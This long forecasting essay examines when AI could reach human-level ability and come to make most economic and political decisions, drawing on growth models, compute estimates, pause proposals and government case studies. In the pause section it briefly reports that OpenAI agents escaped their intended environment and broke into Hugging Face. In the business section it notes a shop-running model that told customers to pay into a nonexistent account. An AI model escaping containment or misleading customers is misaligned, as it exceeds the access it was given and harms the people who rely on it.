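Robots lag well behind software. Many things that people do without thinking, such as walking across a cluttered room, are hard for machines because the human brain evolved to do them over a very long time. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox, and it applies to perception as well as movement. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that leading AI systems still struggled to reason about physical space and count the objects in a picture.

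Driverless cars, among the most successful robots, took about twenty years to develop. Second Thoughts explains that Waymo improved its cars by repeatedly testing them on real roads. When the company rented a parking lot in San Francisco for idle cars, the cars began honking at one another at night, which its engineers had evidently not foreseen. An AI can attempt a programming problem thousands of times in an hour, but a robot learning to load a dishwasher has to wait for each attempt to finish and may break plates.

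Faster AI research could also improve the software that controls robots. But METR measured the recent acceleration only on tasks that a computer can grade, so its results provide little evidence about robotics.

Slow progress in robotics could delay HLMI by many years without delaying AI's ability to make most large decisions. HLMI includes manual work such as wiring a house, but an AI system doesn't need a robot body to set interest rates or plan a military campaign.

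### Chips, money, power and data

Erdil also argued that AI will need far more chips. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at tasks such as researching a topic online. Because this advantage shrinks on tasks that suit the human brain, he expected AI to need at least as much computing power as the brains of the workers it replaces.

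At an estimated 10¹⁵ operations per second each, the brains of eight billion people together perform about 8 × 10²⁴ operations per second. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-center chips together could perform about 4 × 10²¹, or about 1/2,000 as many. Erdil calculated that in 20 years AI chips could have about ten times the computing power of all human brains if the world were spending $10 trillion a year on them by then.

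Newer figures suggest that AI chips will match human brains much earlier. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year. If the chips' total computing power keeps growing at this rate, it will pass that of all human brains in about 2033. Automating AI research would take far less computing power. By Erdil's own figures, the chips of late 2024 could have run four million AI workers as efficient as people, which is too few to replace the world's office workers but many times the number of AI researchers.

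The growth depends on rising budgets, however, and it has already slowed from about sixfold in 2023. Companies get more computing power each year because they spend more and because chips improve. Suppose a dollar buys a third more computing power every year. If budgets rise fast enough for purchases to grow 2.5-fold a year, purchases will be a thousand times larger after seven and a half years. If budgets stay flat, the same increase will take 24 years.

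Spending on chips can't keep growing this fast for long. Companies spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's chips in 2024. If that doubled every year, it would reach $12.8 trillion in 2031, more than a tenth of the world's current economic output. Spending could continue to grow like this only if AI had already made the economy much larger. Alexander expects a shortage of computing power even sooner, around 2028.

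Slower growth in computing power would probably slow software progress too, since researchers need chips to test new methods. If AI still cannot do most work by the early 2030s, reaching that point could therefore take much longer. This may help explain why even Lifland saw some chance that the Automated Coder would not arrive until after 2070.

Electricity supply also limits growth. The largest AI data centers use about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. A data center a thousand times as large would need about twice the average electricity consumption of the United States, unless chips became more efficient. Voters could also block new construction. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that data centers became a prominent issue in the 2026 election campaigns. But better chips have eased much of this pressure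 so far. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips.

Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that shortages of data or energy will slow progress before 2030, and equally plausible that progress will continue at its current rate or accelerate. Developers now get around part of the data problem with reinforcement learning, but this requires a way to grade the AI's attempts, and no computer can grade a five-year business strategy. A thousand copies of an AI could run a thousand businesses and share what they learned, but they would still have to wait five years to see the results.

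### A base rate for AGI

Another argument for late dates is based only on how long people have been trying to build AI, not on how it works. Karnofsky used a simple version, Laplace's rule of succession, which gives implausibly high probabilities of success in a project's first years. In 2021 Tom Davidson developed a better version, which he called semi-informative priors, for Open Philanthropy.

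Davidson starts with the chance *f* that researchers would succeed in their first year. Each year of failure makes success in the next year a little less likely. After *N* years of failure, the chance of success within the next *m* years is:

*m* / (1/*f* + *N* + *m* − 1)

With *f* = 1/2 this is Laplace's rule. Davidson argued for a much lower value, between 1/100 and 1/1,000, with 1/300 as his central estimate. Counting from 1956 to the end of 2026 gives *N* = 70, and the years 2050 and 2100 are then 24 and 74 years away. With *f* = 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 24 / (300 + 70 + 24 − 1), or about 6%. Other values give:

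| Chance of success in the first year | AGI by 2050 | AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 25% | 51% |
| 1/100 | 12% | 30% |
| 1/300 | 6% | 17% |
| 1/1,000 | 2% | 6% |

This is the strongest argument for dates after 2100, but it gives every year of research equal weight. Far more people work on AI now than in 1956, and AI does some of the research. If each year until 2050 counts as ten average past years, *m* rises from 24 to 240 and the central estimate for 2050 rises from 6% to 39%. Some of Davidson's calculations allowed for growth in research and computing power, which is one reason his overall estimates were higher than those from the simple formula.

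The method also deliberately leaves out how capable AI has already become. If the progress of 2026 was 20 times as likely in a world that will have AGI by 2050 as in one that will not, the odds of AGI by 2050 rise from 6:94 to 120:94, or about 56%. The factor of 20 is a guess, but anyone who still believes the 6% has to argue that such progress is almost no evidence of how close AGI is.

Second Thoughts argues that people tend to underestimate how long complicated projects will take, because surprises cause delays more often than they save time. That should make forecasters suspicious of any scenario in which everything goes right. But since 2022 most forecasters have overestimated how long AI would take to gain new abilities.

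### Could people slow AI down on purpose?

The idea of slowing AI development gained some support within AI companies in 2026. In June, Anthropic urged companies to consider slowing or pausing development, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), which had itself called for a pause in 2023. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask for a slowdown to begin.

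OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in September. 杨 reports in *AI面临失控？* that Pachocki said he hoped companies would slow down voluntarily until they had common safety standards. Yet OpenAI was also aiming to build a fully automated AI researcher in less than two years. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the company had paused parts of its work on its most advanced models after its agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

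The AI Futures Project has proposed a much longer delay. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it calls "the least bad plan we currently know of." The plan would slow research so that superintelligence arrives in 2040, when society might be better prepared for it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group does not think people can prevent superintelligence altogether. In August it followed up with *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for regulating American developers.

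These proposals have considerable support. Most AI researchers in the survey that Sandle reported favored a slowdown or halt. In an October poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to Ortutay and Sanders. But neither group can slow the companies down by itself, and President Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage.

Axios reports that a Treasury official made the same argument, saying that the US can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause." TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China has called the American proposal a "Cold War tactic."

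In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) uses game theory to analyze whether to let AI begin improving itself when a rival faces the same choice. In an invented example that shows why trust matters, two countries each get 3 points if both wait and 1 point if both start. If only one starts, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better by starting, whatever the other does.

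Suppose instead that starting alone is so dangerous that it is worth only 2 points. Each country now prefers to wait if its rival waits, but still prefers to start if its rival starts. If a country thinks its rival will wait with probability *q*, waiting is worth 3*q* on average and starting is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so waiting is better only if *q* is above 50%. Governments that agreed about the danger might therefore still race if neither could check what the other was doing.

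### What verification would need

Inspectors would need to know where the advanced chips are. Locating them is probably the easiest part, because few companies can make such chips and large data centers are hard to hide. Governments could require manufacturers to record every sale, then send inspectors to count the chips in each data center and look for sites with unexplained power use.

Finding out what the chips were doing would be much harder. Developers can use the same chips to answer customers' questions, train a new model or run thousands of AI research agents. Inspectors might need equipment on the chips that records how developers use them, but companies and governments would worry that it could expose commercial or military secrets. Nuclear inspectors can count missiles, but an improved training method is information that someone can copy in seconds. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling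 for a slowdown* (2026) quotes an expert who thinks a slowdown could be even harder to negotiate than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War.

Better software would also gradually weaken any limit on computing power. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, then after five years a developer could stay within a fixed limit and train a model that would have needed 243 times as much computing power at the start. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit or also restrict software research, which is even harder to inspect.

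If the US approached China about an AI pause now, Alexander thinks there is a 15% chance that the talks would produce a well-designed pause that satisfied both countries and most of the AI safety community. He thinks Chinese leaders have some reason to agree, since they worry about AI's risks and their companies are behind. His estimate does not cover talks held after a major AI disaster, which could make both governments more willing to compromise.

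### Delays of a few years and delays past 2050

Some obstacles add a fixed delay, while others slow all the progress that remains. If a shortage of electricity halts progress for three years, AI arrives three years later. If the pace falls to a fifth, five years of remaining work take 25. For AI to arrive after 2050, it has to take more than 24 years from the end of 2026. If it is two years away at today's pace, progress would have to average less than a twelfth of that pace to delay it that long. If it is ten years away, an average of a little less than half today's pace would be enough to delay it past 2050.

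Most of the obstacles would probably delay the dates by years rather than decades. Companies can build power stations and chip factories within several years, and a pause at one developer lasts only as long as its managers will let competitors catch up. Even the proposals and forecasts best known for late dates mostly fall before 2050. Plan A aims for 2040, and Erdil's median for remote work is about 2045. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his median for US economic growth above 5% a year as 2055–2060, but growth also depends on how widely people adopt AI.

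A delay past 2050 is much more likely if investment collapses while AI still lacks important abilities. Slower progress would discourage investors, and less investment would slow progress further. AI development could also be delayed that long if it needs a new scientific idea. The successes of 2026 make both problems less likely, especially for work that computers can check, but do not rule them out for work that depends on long experience and judgment.

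Governments could also deliberately delay AI past 2050, even if it were only a year or two away. But an agreement signed in 2027 would have to survive six US presidential elections before 2050, while improvements in computers and software kept making it easier to break.

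## How soon could AI make most economic decisions?

Even after AI can do nearly all paid work, companies will still have to buy it, reorganize around it and let it make decisions. Forecasters disagree about how fast the economy would change, with estimates of economic growth in the 2040s ranging from about 2.5% a year to more than 30%.

### How growth could become explosive

Companies can invest in more machines and buildings, but they can't manufacture more people. If AI could replace workers, they could buy labor as well. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, show the effect with a standard production function:

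*Y* = *A* × *L*^0.7 × *K*^0.3

*Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of workers (human or AI) and *K* is capital, such as machines. If an economy doubles its machines but not its workers, output rises by only 23%, because 2^0.3 is 1.23. If it doubles both, output doubles. The economy can then build twice as many new AI workers and machines as before, so it can keep growing quickly even if technology never improves.

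The growth rate depends on the cost of an AI worker, *c*, and on *s*, the share of output that the economy invests. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as world output exceeding its previous record by more than 30% in a year. They calculate that an economy like that of the US would grow this fast if:

*c* ≤ *s*^(10/7) × $150,000

In 2023, hardware that could match a brain performing 10¹⁵ operations per second cost about $15,000. At that price per AI worker, the economy would have to invest about 20% of its output, which is normal for a rich country. But some estimates of the brain's speed are ten times higher, and if they are right, an AI worker would cost $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Hardware prices were halving every two and a half years, so a tenfold fall would take a little over eight years. For physical work, adding a $100,000 industrial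 robot to each $15,000 AI worker would raise the required investment to 83% of output.

AI workers could also do research, which would make growth accelerate. Estimates for the US suggest that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25%. An economy that doubled its workers, machines and research would therefore produce about 2.5 times as much, rather than twice as much, and could double them again sooner.

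Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth at about even by 2100. They think regulation is unlikely to prevent it, because the gains from breaking the rules would be so large. From the 1780s, for example, Britain tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers took both abroad anyway, and Britain had repealed the bans by the 1840s.

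Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a larger model of the same loop. Investment pays for chips and for research into better hardware and software. These let AI do more kinds of tasks and supply more "digital workers" for the tasks it can already do. Output rises, and part of it pays for the next round of chips and research. In the model, tasks that AI can't do hold back total output, and companies pay more per chip if they expand too quickly.

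In the model, growth accelerates long before AI can do everything. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth may exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and reach 30% once it can do 50–70% of them. They also ran a version with cautious investors, companies that capture little of the value of their research, and displaced workers who never find other work. Growth still reached 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks.

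GATE's short-range forecasts show that it leaves out something important. With its default settings, it predicts 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. It also estimates that the optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, fifty times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had announced for their Stargate data centers. Either investors were missing an enormous opportunity or they could see obstacles that the model omits, such as shortages of data and laws that reserve some jobs for people. The model is better evidence that growth could accelerate greatly than it is of when that will happen.

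### Weak links

The Stanford economist Charles Jones expects large effects from AI but thinks they will take decades. His main reason, given in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), is that production consists of many interdependent tasks, so the slowest or least reliable one limits the whole. He calls these limiting tasks weak links. For example, failed rubber seals were enough to destroy the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, however good its other parts were.

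The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, the economy needs some of every task. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what happens when AI makes a share *s* of spending free and leaves everything else unchanged:

new output ÷ old output = (1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

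Suppose that half of all spending goes to tasks that AI can make free, such as writing software, and half to tasks that it can't speed up, such as nursing. If σ is 0.5, output doubles, and further improvements in AI can't raise it any higher. If σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, output rises by only 35%.

This calculation leaves the programmers idle. If they and their equipment moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, the economy could do twice as much of that work. Erdil and Besiroglu allow for such moves in a similar calculation, and their formula gives much larger gains:

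| Elasticity (σ) | Output if the other tasks stay unchanged | Output if freed workers and equipment move to them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 0.75 | 8 times | 16 times |

Jones and Tonetti also consider AI that makes all cognitive work free, which they assume is a third of the economy. Output would rise by about 19% if nothing else changed, and by about 78% if everyone who did that work became equally productive elsewhere. The increase would probably lie between the two at first, because people would need time to retrain, for example from accountant to electrician.

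The choice of σ matters just as much. GATE's default is equivalent to about 0.6, twice the value Jones and Tonetti use. Published estimates range from roughly 0.4 to 0.9, but they measure how easily machines in general have replaced labor in the past. Nobody has measured σ for an economy in which AI can do most tasks.

Past growth supports the lower forecasts. Average US income has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, through the arrival of electricity, antibiotics and the internet. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's point that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, while its user is nowhere near 100 million times more productive. Perhaps the economy needed all these inventions just to keep growing at 2%. But none of them could replace human labor in general,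 as explosive-growth models assume AI can.

Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. If machines throughout the economy keep improving at their historical rate, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at a constant growth rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and incomes in the model become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. Jones and Tonetti regard this second simulation as extreme.

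Some critics think even the fast version is too slow. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) expects automation to happen earlier and therefore predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to how seriously each side takes weak links.

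### AI as a normal technology

People may also be slow to adopt AI that already works. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they don't mean that AI's effects will be small. They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

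Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from a review on the legal website Jotwell, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool based on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool. On this view, most recent advances in AI are inventions, and better test scores do little to speed up adoption by law firms.

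New technologies have usually taken decades to spread, as electricity did in American factories. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they rebuilt their factories around production lines, with a motor for each machine. Jones estimates that computers took about fifty years to change the economy. Companies might similarly have to redesign their departments, contracts and training before AI makes them much more productive.

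In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan says explicitly that the framework holds unless there is a break with the past, for example because AI begins to improve itself. Even then, he argues, no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He expects jobs to change radically and hopes that people and AI will achieve a combined "co-superintelligence." Three months later, METR found that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research, so the exception may turn out to matter more than the framework.

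Critics have focused on what AI will be able to do. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) writes that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, including managing other AIs. Companies could pay people to record any kind of work and train AI on the recordings. If AI could do everything better than people, theahura thinks it would follow almost automatically that no jobs would remain.

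That conclusion leaves out the adoption period, the main subject of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. A hospital could have a perfect AI administrator and still take ten years to change its contracts, computer systems and insurance. But the criticism does weaken the comparison with electricity because, unlike an electric motor, an AI that can do everything people can do could plan the reorganization, write the new software and train the staff. The remaining delays would come from construction, regulation and people's reluctance to change.

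### What economists expect

In the largest study of economists' forecasts so far, most economists expected powerful AI but an ordinary economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy organizations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants about eight hours on average. They forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050, first based on their own expectations and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030.

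In the rapid scenario, which resembles the one in LEAP's survey, AI can run a business as well as a highly competent chief executive by 2030, and robots can work in any home or factory. Economists on average gave this scenario a 14% chance and the moderate one 47%.

| Forecast | Economists' own expectations | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Annual growth around 2030 | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Annual growth around 2050 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
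| Share of adults working or looking for work in 2050 | 58% | 55% |

The economists' forecast of 2.5% growth is somewhat above typical official and private forecasts. Experts as a whole expected growth of around 4% in the rapid scenario. In 2025 about 62% of adults were working or looking for work. Experts attributed roughly half of the projected fall to 55%, or about 10 million jobs, to AI, and most of the rest to trends such as an aging population. The median economist also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of US wealth by 2050 in the rapid scenario, a share last seen in 1939.

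The growth forecasts for the rapid scenario are surprisingly low. If AI and robots could do nearly everything by 2030, Erdil and Besiroglu's model would allow growth of more than 30% a year, but the top of the economists' typical 80% range for 2050 was only 7%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the economists pointed to the decades that earlier technologies took to raise productivity, shortages of chips and energy, aging populations, and trade wars. Several doubted that any developed country could sustain growth above 10%, because none ever has.

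Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. Faster AI progress in 2026 might therefore have changed these forecasts only slightly. Economists have good evidence about how earlier technologies spread, but no economy has had machines that could replace most workers. Economists' expertise may therefore be less useful in the rapid scenario than in the others.

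### The economy in 2026

The US economy was growing quickly in late 2026, but mostly not because AI had made workers more productive. Consumer spending and business investment in AI drove output up at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, according to Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). Building a data center adds to output even if no one later uses it well. If AI were making workers much more productive, output per hour should have grown faster than before. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour had grown 2.1% over the previous year, at the low end of the range of growth rates from the previous two years.

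The decline in labor's share of US income fits the models in which AI replaces labor. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which labor's share is below half. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations of full automation, all income eventually goes to the owners of capital. But a single year's figure also reflects ordinary changes in profits, and can't show how much of the fall AI caused.

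AI has reached individual users much faster than it has changed companies. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, less than four years after releasing ChatGPT, but AI helped with only about 6% of US work tasks at the end of 2025. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), a survey of Claude users, found that the best-paid and worst-paid occupations reported the largest productivity gains. Respondents most often said that AI let them take on new kinds of tasks. Such gains can help workers while hardly affecting national output. The historian Vinsel (2026) writes in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* that people are adopting AI "in the most normal way imaginable."

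Lack of ability is unlikely to keep AI from doing office work for much longer. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues had experienced workers judge AI's answers to more than 3,000 kinds of text-based tasks from their own occupations. For tasks that take a person three or four hours, the share of acceptable answers rose from about 50% in mid-2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, AI will have a success rate of 80–95% on most such tasks by 2029, though only to a minimally acceptable standard. Mertens and colleagues warn that companies could take substantially longer to adopt AI for this work.

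### From doing the work to making the decisions

None of the growth models represents a transfer of decisions from people to AI. In GATE, an imaginary planner makes every investment choice. An economy's growth rate doesn't indicate whether people or AI decide what to build, since people could still be deciding at 20% growth a year and AI could be deciding at 2%.

Weak links are a better reason to expect slow growth than to expect continued human control. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people will probably still do for decades, such as comforting a patient with dementia, rewiring an old building, teaching kindergarten and negotiating a delicate business deal. Only the last usually involves a large economic decision. AI could choose which hospitals to build while nurses and electricians remained in short supply.

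Human decisions might become the slowest step. Jones notes that computers can calculate very quickly but "we humans must still decide" which calculations are worth doing. Suppose a team needs 40 hours to analyze an investment and a manager needs four more to review it. Skipping the review saves 9% of the total time. If AI cuts the analysis to six minutes, skipping the review saves 98%. As AI gets faster, a company gains proportionally more by removing the reviewer, provided that the mistakes she would have caught cost less than the delay.

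### Trading, prices and small businesses

Financial firms stopped having a person approve most share trades long ago, because prices change faster than anyone can read them. The firms still choose the strategies and how much money to risk. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of unintended orders and lost about $440 million in 45 minutes, before staff could stop it. People depend on automated trading decisions but have kept a way to interrupt them, because exchanges now pause trading automatically when a share price moves too far.

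Online sellers have also automated many of their prices. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two Amazon sellers offering a book about flies for millions of dollars. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, and the rival's program set its price at 1.27 times the first seller's. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, until one copy cost more than $23 million. A person then reset the price. The programs had calculated the prices using rules that people had chosen and could change once they noticed the problem.

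Running a whole business requires many kinds of decisions, and AI has been much less reliable at it. In 2025 Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with suppliers, while people filled the shelves. The shop lost money. The model sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

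Newer models did better in a second trial later that year, but employees could still talk them into bad deals. The AI managers were ready to agree on a price for onions months ahead until someone pointed out that US law has banned onion futures since 1958. AI managers also struggled in the café and shop that 80,000 Hours described in 2026. These trials show that AI can hold a manager's job for a while, but they are too small and too dependent on human supervisors to show that it could run a large company.

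### What company law requires

Company law keeps formal authority with people. Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, requires every director to be human, and Britain requires at least one human director. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that an AI system could still control a US limited liability company if the company's human members wrote suitable rules and then left. This loophole has mattered little in practice so far, because an AI can gain effective control of a company without it. A board can legally approve every plan an AI system proposes, as long as the directors can show they took reasonable care.

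Liability gives companies a reason to be cautious about letting AI make decisions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A company that has to pay for an AI system's mistakes will want a person to check the system's larger decisions.

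The same pressure could reverse once AI clearly makes better decisions than managers. Suppose a manager and an AI system disagree about 20 loans, and the AI later proves right about 15 of them. A manager who always overrules it gets those 15 wrong, and her shareholders might ask why she ignored the better advice. Unless she can tell in advance which five the AI will get wrong, accepting all its decisions is the safest choice for both her career and the company.

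This pressure will be strongest where decisions are frequent and results come quickly, as with prices, stock levels, advertising and small loans. It will be weaker for mergers, factory closures and large investments, which account for much of the capital at stake. Those decisions are rare, their results take years to appear, and it is hard to know what would have happened otherwise, so it would take a long time to show that an AI system made better choices.

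### How long the transfer might take

If AI could do nearly all cognitive work by 2030, the economy would depend on it between 2050 and 2080 if the delay were 20 to 50 years, as it was for electricity and computers. With a delay of five to ten years, the economy would depend on it between 2035 and 2040. If AI could do the work only by 2045, Erdil's median for remote jobs, the economy would not depend on it until 2050 or later, even with the shorter delay.

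Businesses will probably adopt AI faster than they adopted electricity, because software spreads quickly and AI could help with its own adoption. AI might take over routine decisions within about a decade of being able to make them well. The largest decisions would probably take longer, because boards would want to see results first and owners would have to give up a power they value for its own sake. For AI to make most economic decisions by 2050, weighted by the money at stake, it would probably have to be capable of making them by the mid-2030s, and competition would have to overcome the caution of boards and owners. Governments could also slow the transfer by requiring human approval, as long as they remained willing and able to enforce it.

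## How soon could AI make most political decisions?

Unlike a company, a ministry that refuses to use AI won't lose customers to a faster rival, and it often has to change the law before it can change how it makes decisions. Even so, by late 2026 governments had let software make many small decisions about taxes and benefits, and at least one army had reportedly used it to choose targets. People still made the largest political decisions, such as setting budgets and going to war.

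### What governments have delegated

In September 2025 Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet and promised that public contracts would be free of corruption. Diella had started as a chatbot on a government website. According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), the constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, so the decree on the new cabinet made Rama responsible for the "virtual minister." The government's list of ministers also gives him that responsibility. A month later a computer specialist told DW that Diella was "just a chatbot," and DW found no evidence that it made real decisions.

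Rama has since described a larger role for Diella in a new electronic system for public contracts, which the government was about to start building. In a speech published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, he said Diella would fetch companies' documents from more than 40 public registers and supervise the technical specifications, spending limits and evaluation of bids. The agency adds that people will still make the decisions. The agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj* reports that the economy minister wants AI used in public procurement by autumn of the year after her announcement.

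For now, Albanian officials have both formal authority and effective control, but effective control could shift without any change in the law. If Diella ranked bids and officials always signed a contract with the bidder it ranked first, its ranking would determine who got the money. The people who built the system could also influence the ranking. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging other tenders. The investigation was still under way in August.

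The United Arab Emirates uses AI in many more institutions. Its prime minister announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026, as The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025) reported. The system also advises the boards of all federal bodies and government companies, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System*. Another office uses AI to help draft laws, and Middle East AI News' *UAE Cabinet adopts AI Advisor System* reports that this makes the process up to 70% faster.

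The UAE government also wants AI agents to take over half of its operations, services and tasks within two years. *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) quotes an official who summarizes the plan as "Human leads, AI enables." Gokulan reports in *UAE's next AI leap* that 17 partners had joined the project by late November. The cabinet has also approved Mira, an AI agent that would help people use government services by 2027, according to Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge*.

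The country's rulers have formal authority, and they seem to have effective control too, because they can ignore the AI system's advice. To check this, an outsider would need to know how often the cabinet rejects that advice and what happens when it does. No elected parliament can block the rulers' plans, so they can delegate decisions to AI, or take them back, unusually fast.

Tax and benefit offices have automated decisions for longer. Since 2017, German law has let authorities issue fully automated decisions if a statute permits it and an official would have no discretion. For example, a program can calculate a tax bill from the figures on a return. In such cases the legislature has both formal authority and effective control, because it wrote the rule that the program applies.

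Control is less clear when a program makes a judgment that officials can't examine. The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefits by their risk of error or fraud. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that staff reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand but received no information about why the model had scored them so highly. Although staff had formal authority over each case, the model effectively controlled who came under suspicion. In the wider scandal, the authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents, and the Dutch government resigned over it in January 2021. Ministers could still have stopped using the model, and voters and courts could punish them for how they had used it.

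In war, a wrong decision can kill people before anyone reviews it. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that an Israeli AI system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, said reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examined each target independently.

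One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At an hour each, the review would take about 18 years. If the officers' account is accurate, commanders had formal authority over each strike, but Lavender effectively determined most of the names on the list. Commanders still decided how many civilian deaths to accept and whether to continue the campaign, which mattered more than any single name.

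### What keeps people in charge

Constitutions reserve the highest offices for people. A US president, for example, must be a natural-born citizen at least 35 years old. Changing that would normally take two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so an AI president by 2050 is extremely unlikely. But a human president could still do whatever an AI recommends.

EU law goes further and tries to protect effective human control. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to face solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions, such as when a national law allows these decisions and includes safeguards. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, so a person's formal approval at the end was not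 enough to avoid the rule.

The EU's AI Act, which takes effect in stages, also requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can override or stop them. These systems include many that assess claims for public benefits. The act doesn't cover AI that governments use only for military, defense or national security purposes, so it leaves out some of the most consequential decisions.

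Human review may also fail when the law requires it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the checking the policies expect. Reviewers tend to trust the software too much and often can't tell which of its recommendations are wrong. Requiring a human reviewer therefore doesn't ensure that the reviewer's disagreement will ever change the outcome.

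Governments also need legitimacy, meaning that people accept their right to decide. Voters put up with taxes they dislike partly because they had a say and can vote for someone else next time. An AI system could design a better tax and still lack this consent. Artan Fuga, a member of Albania's Academy of Sciences, told DW that putting technical rationality above political accountability risks "erasing democracy itself."

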